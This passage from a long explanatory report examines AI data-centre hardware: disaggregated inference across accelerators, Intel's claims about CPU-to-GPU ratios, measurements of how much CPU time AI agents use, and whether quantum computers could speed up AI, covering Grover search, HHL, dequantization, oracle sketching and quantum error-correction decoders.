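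Some researchers want to divide the work further. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the conversation's cache, and a feed-forward part, which applies parameters that all users share. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that batching makes the feed-forward part more efficient but not the attention part, because every user's cache is different. The two parts could therefore run on different hardware even within decode. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* simulates a system with separate hardware for attention and feed-forward work in both prefill and decode.

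Commercial systems that split one request between different accelerators are less advanced than the research. In early 2026, Intel and SambaNova, an American company that makes AI accelerators, agreed to design an inference system that combines SambaNova's chips with Intel's Xeon 6 CPUs. In their second-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, Tan and Zinsner (2026) say that the two companies are working on disaggregated inference, and that Intel announced related rack-scale systems with SambaNova and the manufacturer Foxconn. They name no customers and give no speeds, so the project is better evidence that the companies are interested in this approach than that it succeeds.

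Nvidia's products show that the simpler mix of CPU and GPU is well established. Its Grace Hopper unit joins an Nvidia CPU to an Nvidia GPU. For a newer system, the DGX Rubin NVL8, Nvidia chose Intel's Xeon 6 as the host CPU, according to Tan and Zinsner's first-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). The leading GPU maker therefore uses a competitor's CPU in this system, but still makes the expensive part itself.

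### What mixing accelerators costs

The time spent moving data is the easiest drawback to estimate. When prefill and decode run on different chips, the cache has to move between them. A 1-gigabyte cache takes about 20 milliseconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second, which a user would hardly notice in an answer that takes several seconds. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second, it takes 0.8 seconds. The delay is therefore acceptable inside a well-built cluster but a serious obstacle between distant sites, the arrangement *PDD* proposes. Agents face this delay repeatedly because every tool call leads to a new request, although a system that keeps the old cache in place only has to send the new part.

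Idle capacity is harder to avoid. *Cronus* (2025) describes an operator with one strong GPU and one weak one. If the weak GPU does the prefill, users wait a long time for the first token, and the strong GPU is held up whenever prompts are long and answers are short. If the strong GPU does the prefill, it finishes early and sits idle until the weak one catches up with the decoding. *Cronus* splits the prefill between the two GPUs so that the operator can adjust how much work each one does.

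An operator with many chips of each kind can also size the two groups to match average traffic. But traffic varies, which is partly why OpenAI uses Jalapeño for both stages. An operator with identical GPUs can reassign some of them from prefill to decode when answers get longer. Making the two chips more specialised saves more hardware but also raises the risk of idle capacity, because each chip becomes less useful at the other's stage.

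Using several kinds of chip also raises software costs, because engineers have to tune and test every new model on each kind. A company that buys only Nvidia GPUs needs one set of tools, can hire from a large pool of people who know them, and can use the same machines for training when demand for inference is low. For a small operator, these advantages probably outweigh a gain of 6 or 7 per cent from mixing chips.

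Supporters of mixing chips reply that AI can now do much of this work, as it did for Jalapeño. The saving should be largest for AI developers with the best coding models and the largest computing bills. Scarcity is another reason to accept a second kind of accelerator, even if it complicates the software, because the alternative is to serve fewer customers.

### The ratio of GPUs to CPUs

Intel has more to gain from the other half of the mix, the CPU, and supports its case with the ratio of CPUs to GPUs. On the company's earnings call of 23 April 2026, Lip-Bu Tan said that the ratio had risen from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and could move towards parity or beyond (*INTC Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). 新浪网 places the 8:1 and 4:1 figures in his comments on the second-quarter results, but by July Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, was telling analysts that the ratio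 was almost at parity and might eventually favour CPUs (*Q2 2026 Intel Corp Earnings Call*, 2026).

The two executives described the change differently. *Intel CEO Lip Bu Tan crushed Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in April Zinsner said seven or eight GPUs per CPU was typical for training, and three or four for inference. In his account, the ratio depends on the task, and the overall figure is falling because inference is growing faster than training. Tan spoke of a single ratio that had halved over time. Both accounts are good news for CPU makers, but Zinsner's doesn't require engineers to change how they build either kind of system.

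The reported ratio went from 4:1 to near parity in three months. Data centres don't replace hardware that fast, so the July figure can't describe all the machines in use. It may refer to new orders, or only to systems that run agents. Tan linked parity to agentic AI and inference on the same call, which suggests the latter. Intel did not explain how it calculated any of these figures, and it sells the kind of chip whose share it says is rising.

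OpenAI's Jalapeño racks have four accelerators per CPU, Intel's Aurora supercomputer has three and Grace Hopper has one. The ratio has therefore depended on the design for years, and 8:1 was never a universal starting point. The ratio also counts chips that differ greatly in size and price. Zinsner said in April that data centre CPUs were gaining significantly more cores, the parts of a chip that can each run a program independently, so one CPU in 2026 does more than one did when the ratio was 8:1.

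### How much CPU time agents use

Studies that measure agents directly are better evidence than the ratio. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each step took when five kinds of agent ran on two machines. One machine had an Intel CPU and a mid-range Nvidia GPU, and the other was a Grace Hopper unit with a faster GPU. Two of the paper's five authors work for Intel and three are at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

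| Agent's task | Main work outside the model | Share of total time, Intel machine | Share of total time, Grace Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a large document collection | Searching the collection | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Computing molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Web research | Summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Writing software | Running commands and Python code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
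| Mathematics with an online calculator | Calls to the calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

In the mathematics row, the shares are the portion of time not spent running the language model. In most rows, the CPU's share is higher with the faster GPU, because the GPU finishes its part sooner while the CPU's part takes just as long. If GPUs keep improving faster than CPUs, CPU time will become a larger share of the wait even if agents use no more of it. This is a good argument for Intel's position, regardless of who made the measurement.

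However, several choices in the study increase the CPU's share. The models had no more than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones would keep the GPU busy for longer. The document search was exhaustive, whereas many systems use faster approximate methods. A simple CPU program summarised web pages in place of a language model. The paper gives reasons for these choices, including fewer invented facts in the summaries, but the highest percentages come from workloads that are unusually heavy on CPUs.

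*AgentCgroup* (2026) studied coding agents on 144 tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku and the Chinese model GLM. The models' reasoning took 40 to 45 per cent of the total time, start-up took 31 to 48 per cent, and tools took much of the rest. Once the agents were running, tools took an average of 20 per cent of the time with Haiku and 35 per cent with GLM, though the share on single tasks ranged from zero to 86 per cent. Running tests took up the most tool time. Start-up is a less durable source of demand for CPUs than tool use, because an operator could keep sandboxes ready.

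More CPU power does not necessarily shorten a long wait for a CPU. Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University replayed recorded coding tasks on an Intel desktop processor, varying its speed and the number of active cores. They excluded the accelerator's time from the results. Going from one core to four made a single agent's median task only 3 to 5 per cent faster, and going from four to eight added almost nothing. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz gave a 15 per cent gain for one agent and 34 per cent for eight agents at once. Many of an agent's commands evidently run one after another or wait for something other than the processor.

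Adiletta and colleagues also summarise studies of server chips, which had mixed results. Choi and colleagues found that one question-answering workload ran 13 times faster on eight cores than on two. Chang and colleagues ran eight coding agents on a 128-core machine and found that the agents were 1.22 times slower when they shared all the cores than when each had 16 of its own. Yang and colleagues observed that both CPUs and GPUs in ordinary servers are underused much of the time, with short bursts close to full load.

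A single agent, then, often needs little more than one core, so demand for CPUs depends mainly on how many agents run at once. This allows a rough check on Intel's ratio. If the accelerator in the earlier example is handling 130 conversations, and agents spend 55 to 60 per cent of their time on tools and start-up, as *AgentCgroup* found, another 160 to 195 agents would be using CPUs. At one core each, they would need more than one 128-core CPU per accelerator. With only 32 conversations per accelerator, one CPU would be enough for about three accelerators.

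Intel's figures of 4:1 and near parity are therefore both plausible for data centres that mostly run agents, and the ratio depends on how heavily operators load their accelerators. Some agents could share a core while they wait for a disk or website, which would reduce the number of CPUs needed, but others would use several cores. In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues tested a scheduling system called SwarmX on production infrastructure with nearly a million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, according to Adiletta and colleagues. That would be almost eight 128-core CPUs for each GPU.

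Better software could meet part of the need without more chips. Raj and colleagues wrote a scheduler that sends work to the CPU in small overlapping batches, and it cut the median time for some agents by a factor of up to 1.7. Another scheduler shares the machine between CPU-heavy and GPU-heavy requests, and it cut the median time for the less common kind by a factor of up to 2.37. Yang and colleagues' system, Agora, gives idle CPU capacity to other programs. These improvements would slow the growth in CPU purchases, but they would also make agents cheaper to run and might lead customers to use more of them.

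### Demand for Intel's CPUs

Intel's sales suggest that customers are buying more CPUs for AI. Revenue from its data centre and AI business was $6.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 59 per cent more than a year earlier. *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) reports that it rose 78 per cent to $7.3 billion in the third quarter, the fastest growth in 15 years. Intel's shares fell by about 16 per cent after those results, but the company had also forecast a weak fourth quarter and a longer slump in PCs, so the fall does not show that demand for server CPUs is weakening.

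The growth figures cover more than CPUs. The same business sells custom chips, and revenue from those nearly tripled in the second quarter from a smaller base. Prices also rose. Zinsner told analysts in April that he expected price increases to contribute more to growth from the second quarter, although the number of chips sold would remain the main source.

Supply limits sales too, which suggests that the revenue figures understate demand. In April Zinsner declined to say how much revenue Intel was losing for lack of chips, but hinted that it was in the billions. Deutscher reports a September disclosure that Intel could fill only half of its orders. Those orders may exaggerate real need, because customers in a shortage may ask for more than they want or place the same order with two suppliers. But Intel has signed agreements with several large customers, typically for three to five years,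 and most fix volumes and prices. Smaller buyers may feel the shortage less. A builder of scientific computers told Kovar (2026), in *Intel CEO*, that his lead times for components were six to eight weeks in July, which he considered fairly healthy.

Strong demand for CPUs also does not guarantee success for Intel. *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) cites Mercury Research figures showing that Intel's share of the market for x86 processors, the kind that it and AMD make for PCs and servers, fell below 70 per cent in the second quarter for the first time since 1995. Nvidia sells a stand-alone CPU, and Amazon and Google have designed their own with technology from Arm, a British chip designer. Lip-Bu Tan acknowledged in July that Intel was still behind in some areas.

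On 29 October Intel estimated that the market for server CPUs could grow to $200 billion within five years (권, 2026, *인텔 "서버 CPU 수요 급증에 생산능력 확대 주력"*). Intel was more cautious in July. When an analyst asked about a competitor's forecast of $220 billion by 2030, Zinsner doubted that anyone could predict the exact number. The two forecasts are close, but both come from companies that sell CPUs and both assume that the use of agents will keep growing quickly.

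Even at $200 billion, CPUs would be a fairly small part of the spending. Broadcom alone expects about $230 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal year ending in October 2028, well before Intel's five years are up, and that excludes Nvidia's sales. Data centres may still spend most of their chip budgets on accelerators even if they come to hold as many CPUs as GPUs.

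## What a quantum computer could do in an AI data centre

Unlike CPUs and accelerators, quantum computers have no regular use in AI data centres yet. "Quantum AI" can mean that quantum computers speed up AI models, that they produce data for AI to learn from, or that AI helps to run quantum computers. The evidence is strongest for the last of these, which would create demand for AI chips in quantum computing without making quantum computers useful for AI.

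### How a quantum computer computes

Three ordinary bits hold one of eight values at a time, while three qubits can be in a superposition of all eight. Each value has an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and the square of its size is the probability that a measurement will return that value. The number of amplitudes doubles with every added qubit, so 50 qubits have about a quadrillion. But measuring those qubits returns only one 50-bit value and destroys the superposition. Holevo's bound, a theorem from 1973, shows that n qubits can store no more than n retrievable bits.

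Evaluating a function for every value at once is therefore useless by itself, because a measurement would return only one result, at random. A quantum algorithm also needs interference, in which the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. *Bringing photonic quantum computing from the lab to the data centre* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes light-based machines, in which a photon can take two paths through a circuit and interference where the paths meet changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes.

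One qubit is enough for an example. Suppose a function f takes 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1, and the question is whether f(0) equals f(1). The computer starts the qubit at 0 and applies an operation that gives both values the same amplitude. It then evaluates f once, flipping the sign of the amplitude of any value for which f returns 1. A final operation combines the two amplitudes:

Amplitude of 0 = ((−1)^f(0) + (−1)^f(1)) / 2

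Amplitude of 1 = ((−1)^f(0) − (−1)^f(1)) / 2

If f(0) and f(1) are equal, the second amplitude is zero and the measurement always returns 0. If they differ, it always returns 1. An ordinary computer would have to evaluate f twice to learn this. However, the measurement shows only whether the two values are equal, so the method has no advantage for a programmer who needs the values themselves.

Quantum computers suit only some tasks. The problem must have a structure that makes wrong answers cancel out, and the useful answer must be short. Factoring large numbers and simulating molecules meet both conditions, but most programs don't.

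### Why it would not replace GPUs

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a chip like Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, with a quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades. They assumed that the quantum computer would have 10,000 logical qubits and take 10 microseconds per operation. Error correction builds each logical qubit from many physical qubits to make it more reliable than they are.

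| | A100-like GPU | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Data in and out, per second | 10,000 gigabits | 1 gigabit |
| 16-bit multiplications per second | 195 trillion | 10,500 |
| 32-bit integer multiplications per second | 9.75 trillion | 830 |

The 70-billion-parameter model in the inference example needs about 70 billion multiplications for each token. At 10,500 a second, this quantum computer would take 77 days to write one token, whereas the accelerator in that example took 8.75 milliseconds. Better engineering is unlikely to close the gap. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the record of an American research workshop, concludes that quantum computers are unlikely to perform elementary operations faster than classical ones, so any advantage must come from needing fewer operations.

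Grover's search algorithm, from 1996, lets a quantum computer find the one right answer among N possibilities with about √N evaluations, whereas an ordinary computer may have to check all N. This is a quadratic speed-up. Each round flips the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes a measurement slightly more likely to return the right answer. After about √N rounds, a measurement will almost certainly return it.

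Suppose a quantum computer makes 1,000 evaluations a second and an ordinary one makes a trillion.

| Possibilities | Quantum evaluations | Quantum time | Ordinary time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1 million | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 10^18 | 1 billion | 11.6 days | 11.6 days |
| 10^20 | 10 billion | 116 days | 3.2 years |

The two machines break even after a million seconds, or about 12 days. The break-even time is the ordinary computer's rate divided by the square of the quantum computer's rate. A quantum computer ten times as fast would break even in under three hours, while an ordinary computer a hundred times as fast would raise the break-even time to more than three years. Adding machines also helps ordinary computers more than quantum ones. A hundred ordinary computers finish a search a hundred times sooner than one does, but a hundred quantum computers that each search one part of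 it finish only ten times sooner.

Hoefler and colleagues did the same calculation in reverse. They set a limit of a million seconds and worked out how much computation each evaluation could involve if the quantum computer was to win. With a quadratic speed-up, the answer was 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication, so even one multiplication is too many. They compared the quantum computer with a special-purpose chip that has about as many transistors as the A100 and performs 550 trillion multiplications a second. If each evaluation took 550 multiplications, the chip could make a trillion evaluations a second, as in the example above. The quantum computer would manage only about 19 a second instead of 1,000, and would break even after about 87 years.

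The limit is higher for simple yes-or-no logic, at 68 operations per evaluation, but they considered this too low for any non-trivial application. Even that figure may be too high, because it relies on a quantum rate in the paper's methods section that is ten times the rate in its main comparison. The lower rate would allow less than one operation.

Hoefler and colleagues chose assumptions that favour the quantum computer. They ignored several of its overheads and compared it with a single ordinary chip. All three were at Microsoft, which is developing its own quantum computer, so they had little reason to be pessimistic. Their strongest concession is that some evaluations can only run one step at a time, which would slow the ordinary chip about 100,000-fold. The quantum computer could then do several thousand multiplications per evaluation without falling behind, but they call this case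 extremely unrealistic. Larger speed-ups change the result more. A cubic one allows 45,800 multiplications per evaluation and a quartic one 2.8 million. They conclude that quantum computers will be useful for large calculations on small amounts of data, above all in chemistry and materials science. Much of AI does not fit that description because its calculations use large amounts of data.

### How a program reaches a quantum computer

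*Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (Caldwell, Khazraee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of connecting a quantum computer to ordinary ones. In the first, a supercomputer sends it jobs and treats it as a black box, which may need only modest data traffic. The second is a closer connection to nearby ordinary processors, which the quantum processor needs to keep it working while a program runs. Nvidia's NVQLink, a design for this closer connection, links CPUs and GPUs to the quantum processor's control electronics over standard Ethernet and is meant to work with every type of quantum processor.

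Suppose a chemist runs a program to calculate the energy of a molecule. A CPU translates the calculation into a circuit, which is a sequence of operations on qubits, and then translates the circuit into precisely timed pulses of, for example, microwaves or laser light. The control electronics, usually FPGAs, send the pulses to the qubits and read the measurements.

Physical qubits typically make an error once in every few hundred to few thousand operations (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*), so the computer has to correct errors during the calculation. It repeatedly measures helper qubits, which show whether groups of data qubits are still consistent with each other but don't reveal the data. The control electronics send these results, called the error syndrome, to a decoder, a program on a CPU, GPU or dedicated chip that works out which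 errors probably caused them. The decoder returns a correction, which the system usually records in software until a later operation depends on it. At the end, the control electronics measure the logical qubits and return a short string of bits to the chemist's program. The circuit usually has to run many times, since each run gives only one sample.

The decoder must process syndromes at least as fast as they arrive, which is up to about a million times a second in planned systems. If it falls behind, the quantum computer has to wait, more syndromes pile up during the wait, and the waits grow longer until the computer stalls. The decoder must also react quickly when the next operation depends on its result, because the logical qubits can pick up errors in the meantime. These time limits vary with the hardware, since error-correction cycles take about a microsecond on superconducting chips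 but about a millisecond on trapped-ion or neutral-atom machines.

Caldwell and colleagues timed messages from an FPGA to a Blackwell GPU and back. *Quantum Data Processing Unit for Neutral-Atom Quantum Computers* (2026) reports a similar test of NVQLink on a smaller Nvidia computer, with replies from the CPU in one version and the GPU in the other. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) replaces the Ethernet connection with PCIe, the link that connects graphics cards inside a computer.

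| Connection | Typical round trip | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| NVQLink to a Blackwell GPU | 3.84 microseconds | 3.96 at most |
| NVQLink to a smaller computer, CPU replies | 2.74 microseconds | 3.03 at the 99th percentile |
| NVQLink to a smaller computer, GPU replies | 6.40 microseconds | 245 at the 99th percentile |
| PCIe to a GPU | 2.72 microseconds | Not given here |

These times cover only the messages, with no decoding and no quantum processor. On the smaller computer, one message in a hundred took at least 245 microseconds through the GPU, as long as about 245 error-correction cycles on a superconducting chip. Times through the CPU varied much less. The large variation through the GPU may not occur on larger servers, since the Blackwell test found almost none. For the fastest quantum chips, engineers can put the decoder in dedicated hardware beside the control electronics, as in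 *A Scalable Open-Source QEC System with Sub-Microsecond Decoding-Feedback Latency* (2026). A decoder on a GPU is slower, but researchers can change its software while error-correcting codes are still changing.

The quantum computing company Quantinuum tested the whole loop on Helios, its 98-qubit trapped-ion computer, and published the results in December 2026. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes the link to an Nvidia GPU and the error-correcting code, which stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that the next operation depended on the decoder's output at seven points, which gave 128 possible paths through the calculation.

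EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) reports that decoding took a median of 1.17 milliseconds and at most 34.17, against 40 milliseconds for the simplest circuit. The median is about 300 times the NVQLink round trip, so a faster link would hardly help a trapped-ion machine. In a separate benchmark, decoding cut the logical error rate from 10.79 to 0.719 per cent per layer of operations. In the most complex test, a three-qubit logic operation, the outputs were correct only about 65 per cent of the time, even after the team had discarded a quarter of the runs and decoded the final results offline. The Helios tests show that a GPU can decode errors fast enough for a slow quantum computer, but not yet that the two can do useful work together.

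Other research sites are building similar systems. Nvidia's *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU* (2026) lists a hybrid data centre in Korea where the company SDT has connected a quantum processor to Nvidia GPUs. Rojas describes a planned system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that would put a 120-qubit IBM processor next to AMD's GPUs and CPUs.

The decoder for a superconducting chip has to be very close to it, because light takes about 10 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of optical fibre and back. The accelerators that run AI models can be farther away, because a job and its results can travel over an ordinary network. An AI company could therefore use a quantum computer in another city and keep its own data centres as they are.

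### Linear equations and the cost of loading data

The best-known reason to expect faster AI from quantum computers is an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2009, usually called HHL. Many machine-learning methods, such as fitting a simple classifier, come down to solving the equations Ax = b, where A is a grid of known numbers, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. For N unknowns, the number of steps grows roughly as follows:

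Standard classical method: N × s × √κ × log(1/ε)

HHL: log N × s² × κ² / ε

Here s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, and ε is the error the user will accept. The condition number κ measures how much a small change in b can change x. With a billion unknowns, N is a billion but log N is only about 30, so the speed-up is exponential in the size of the problem. Later versions reduced the running time added by a large κ or a small ε.

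The speed-up holds only if A has few non-zero entries in each row, κ is small, and the computer can quickly prepare b as a quantum state. The solution, x, is also a quantum state. Thirty qubits can hold a billion unknowns as amplitudes, but measuring them returns only 30 bits. A user can estimate an overall property of x, such as a weighted sum, but reading out every unknown would take at least about a billion runs and cancel the speed-up.

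Loading ordinary data can also cancel HHL's advantage. If A has ten 16-bit entries in each of a billion rows, the future quantum computer described by Hoefler and colleagues would need 160 seconds to read it once. A GPU could read it 10,000 times in that time, and the classical method needs only about 50 passes if κ is 100 and an error of 1 per cent is acceptable. HHL keeps its advantage if a short formula can generate A, which is possible for some physics problems but not for a table of customer records.

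One proposed solution is quantum random-access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored entries in superposition. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to keep a QRAM running could often solve the problem themselves. HHL is also a poor match for language models because it solves sparse systems of equations, while language models mainly multiply dense grids of numbers, with non-linear steps in between.

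In 2018 Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, removed another expected speed-up. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed a quantum algorithm for recommending products. Its running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of users and products, and researchers thought it might be exponentially faster than any classical method. While trying to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, Tang found one that came close.

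The quantum algorithm relied on a data structure that made each customer's ratings quick to load. Tang realised that this structure also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random with probability proportional to their squares, just as measuring the loaded quantum state would. Because a few tastes explain most people's ratings, a fairly small sample can approximate the whole table. The classical running time also grows with the logarithm of the table's size, but it rises much faster with the number of tastes and the precision required. The quantum algorithm may still be faster, but its advantage is no longer exponential.

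Tang and others then found similar classical algorithms for clustering, for finding the main patterns in a dataset, and for equations in which A has a simple underlying structure. These algorithms do not cover the sparse equations for which HHL was designed, but they show that some apparent quantum speed-ups came from generous assumptions about data access. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) argues that the case for a quantum speed-up is stronger for factoring, because classical methods have performed poorly on it for so long.

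### The newest results on learning

Zhao and colleagues have the strongest new result for ordinary data. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, avoids QRAM by reading random samples one at a time and discarding each after use. Suppose a function f has N possible inputs and the computer receives M random samples of the form (x, f(x)). For each sample, it rotates the amplitude of x by an angle of πN × f(x) / M. Each input appears about M/N times, so the rotations total about π wherever f(x) is 1. A rotation by π flips the amplitude's sign, as in the one-qubit example, so the computer performs this operation across all inputs without storing the dataset. An algorithm that needs the operation Q times uses about NQ²/ε samples.

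They proved that a quantum computer whose size grows only with a power of log N can solve certain equations, classify items and find the main pattern in a dataset this way. A classical machine needs memory nearly proportional to N to do the same. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture about computing. In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, they estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers, depending on the classical method.

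The advantage is mainly in memory, and ordinary computers have plenty of that. Storing 60 million numbers (a million times 60) at four bytes each takes about 240 megabytes, less than a cheap phone holds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that classical machines with enough memory may be faster in practice. They also proved a speed advantage for data that keep changing, but only over machines with too little memory.

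Larger datasets make memory scarcer, but they also take the quantum computer longer to process. A trillion numbers take up four terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 Jalapeño chips. Reading a trillion samples would take 116 days if each needed only one 10-microsecond operation, and each needs more than one. Zhao and colleagues suggest performing many of the operations in parallel, which might reduce this time greatly. The method looks most promising for streams of data too large to store, such as those from large physics experiments, if the quantum computer can keep pace.

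Other researchers have examined the assumptions. The samples should be independent, and *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) notes that correlated samples add overhead and that every use of the operation consumes a new batch. Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, adds that the qubits must keep their state while the whole stream arrives and that the computer must accept new data during a run. Quantum computing services usually take a complete circuit as a job, so Markidis tried preparing the circuits in advance for a DNA-matching task. This gives up the proven memory advantage, and the circuits were still too long for current devices.

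Small quantum computers may show an advantage sooner if the data themselves are quantum states, for example from a physics experiment. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning from such states. One processes each state on a quantum computer and learns which measurement to make. The other measures every state in a fixed way and analyses the results on an ordinary computer, which is assumed to have unlimited power. With 30 to 40 noisy qubits, the fixed method would take months or years to match the quantum method's accuracy. The team extrapolated this result from simulations of up to 22 qubits, and calls the task contrived. The result has little bearing on AI data centres today, because text, images and computer code are not quantum states.

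### Quantum computers as a source of training data

A quantum computer could produce training data for an AI model without running any part of the model. It could calculate properties of molecules or materials that are too hard for ordinary computers to calculate, and the AI model could learn from the results to predict the properties of similar ones. This avoids most of the loading problem, because both the description of a molecule and the answer are short.

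*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) argues for this approach. It draws on theoretical results that some quantum systems are very hard to simulate from scratch but easy for a simple classical model trained on data from similar cases. The quantum computer would produce the training data, and ordinary hardware would do the training and inference. These results show that the approach can work in principle, but not that it would improve the AI models chemists use now.

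AI models for chemistry often learn from approximate calculations on ordinary computers, which can supply millions of examples. A quantum computer would supply far fewer, which may be a problem. One common target is the energy of FeMoco, the part of an enzyme that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A benchmark study, summarised in a later post on Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* (2026) page, estimates that calculating this energy in five days would take about 100,000 times the computational reach of today's processors. Even then, one machine would produce only 73 such results a year. They would have to be much more accurate than the approximate ones to be worth having, perhaps to correct a model already trained on approximate data.

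Easier simulations could provide data sooner. Quantinuum reports that its Helios quantum computer already runs circuits that known classical methods cannot practically simulate. The company also says that no quantum computer without error correction has shown a broadly accepted, repeatable advantage on a production-level industrial workload.

### AI that helps run quantum computers

The decoder is the clearest use of AI in quantum computing. A neural network can learn from examples which errors tend to cause which syndromes, including patterns that a simple model of the hardware misses. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (2025) tests AlphaQubit 2, a neural decoder from Google DeepMind, on codes of different distances. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change a logical qubit without detection. A greater distance gives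 more protection but takes more qubits.

AlphaQubit 2 needs less than 100 microseconds per cycle for distances up to 27. That is fast enough for trapped ions and neutral atoms but about 100 times too slow for superconducting chips. A faster version is fast enough for superconducting chips up to distance 11 on the surface code, a widely used error-correcting code. It is slightly less accurate than the full version but more accurate than the other decoders that are fast enough at that distance. Nvidia offers a mixed approach, in which a neural network first processes the syndrome and a conventional decoder then completes the decoding, according to its *CUDA-Q QEC 0.6 Enables Real-Time QEC with NVQLink* (2026). But a GPU can speed up decoding without AI, and the decoder in the Helios experiment was a conventional algorithm.

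AI may also help keep quantum computers calibrated as their qubits drift over time, so that the decoder has up-to-date information about errors. Caldwell and colleagues expect machine learning to increase the computing power that calibration requires.

They also estimate how much hardware an AI decoder would need. A network with 25 million parameters performs about 50 million operations each time it runs. At a million cycles a second, that is 50 trillion operations a second for each logical qubit. For 100 logical qubits, with a tenfold margin for other work, the total is 50 quadrillion operations a second. This equals the combined peak speed of about 11 of the accelerators in the earlier inference example, a very small number by the standards of AI data centres.

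Slower quantum computers may need much less hardware for decoding. *Real-time decoder for a MegaQuOp quantum computer using a single CPU* (2026) describes a decoder fast enough for a trapped-ion design with up to 408 logical qubits and millions of logical operations. The decoder would need only one ordinary processor of the general kind Intel already sells, though no one has built a quantum computer of that size.

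## Whether quantum computing can be in wide use within three to five years

A few industries might be using quantum computers for hard calculations by late 2031, the end of the period Lip-Bu Tan reportedly gave in Singapore. Routine use in AI data centres by then is very unlikely. Several companies plan to finish large error-corrected machines in 2029 or 2030, which is early enough for his forecast. But some of those machines would still be too small for the best-studied useful problems, and AI developers have no regular use for quantum computers.

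### What "mainstream" could mean

If "mainstream" means that customers can buy a quantum computer, quantum computing became mainstream years before Tan's forecast. The Canadian company D-Wave sold its first machine in 2011, and IBM has let outside users run programs on its quantum processors over the internet since 2016.

Customers also pay for quantum computing already, largely to experiment. Globes' *Intel buys Israeli quantum computing co Classiq for $2.2b* (2026) reports that BMW, HSBC and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo have developed applications with Classiq's software. According to 商傳媒's *英特爾執行長陳立武預測：量子晶片將成運算第三極* (2026), the US Commerce Department announced $2.013 billion for nine quantum companies in May 2026, and an executive order in June required the federal government to build a quantum computing system for research by 2028. Public spending on this scale could make the industry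 look mainstream before its machines are worth the price to other customers.

A stricter test is whether customers pay for a quantum computer because it does a job better or more cheaply than an ordinary one. Quantinuum itself says that no machine without error correction has clearly met this test. By this standard, Tan's date could prove right or wrong. Routine use in AI data centres is harder still, because it also requires an AI task that suits quantum computers.

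Three weeks before the panel, Tan spoke at a conference in Denver run by the software company Splunk. He said that quantum computers usually have tens or hundreds of qubits and that commercial use might need more than a million, 商傳媒 reports. He called cooling a main challenge and expected significant progress on it within three to five years. In Singapore he gave the same span for mainstream use of quantum computing. He may have become more optimistic, or a reporter may have combined two remarks. But if cooling only improves between 2029 and 2031, manufacturers would have very little time to build million-qubit machines and find customers for them in the same period.

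### From physical to logical qubits

The gap between hundreds of qubits and a million comes mostly from error correction. A logical qubit is more reliable than the physical qubits that encode it only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a certain threshold. Encoding the logical qubit in more physical qubits then makes it steadily more reliable, whereas above the threshold each added qubit introduces more errors than it helps correct.

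Google reported in December 2024 that its Willow chip was below the threshold for the surface code. The chip had 105 qubits, and Google used 101 of them to store one logical qubit at distance 7. The logical error rate was 0.143 per cent per correction cycle, and it fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance went up by two. The experiment is now two years old, and it only stored a logical qubit without calculating with it. It still gives the clearest numbers for working out the overhead:

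Logical error rate per cycle = 0.143% / 2.14^((d − 7)/2)

Physical qubits per logical qubit = 2d² − 1

Here d is the distance. The second formula gives 97 qubits at distance 7; Google used four more to remove a particular kind of error. Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 logical qubits for 10 million cycles, which would take Willow about 11 seconds. Errors then have 10 billion chances to occur, so the logical error rate has to be around one in 10 billion.

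| Target error rate per cycle | Physical qubits per logical qubit, at Willow's error rates | The same, with physical errors halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,457 | 449 |
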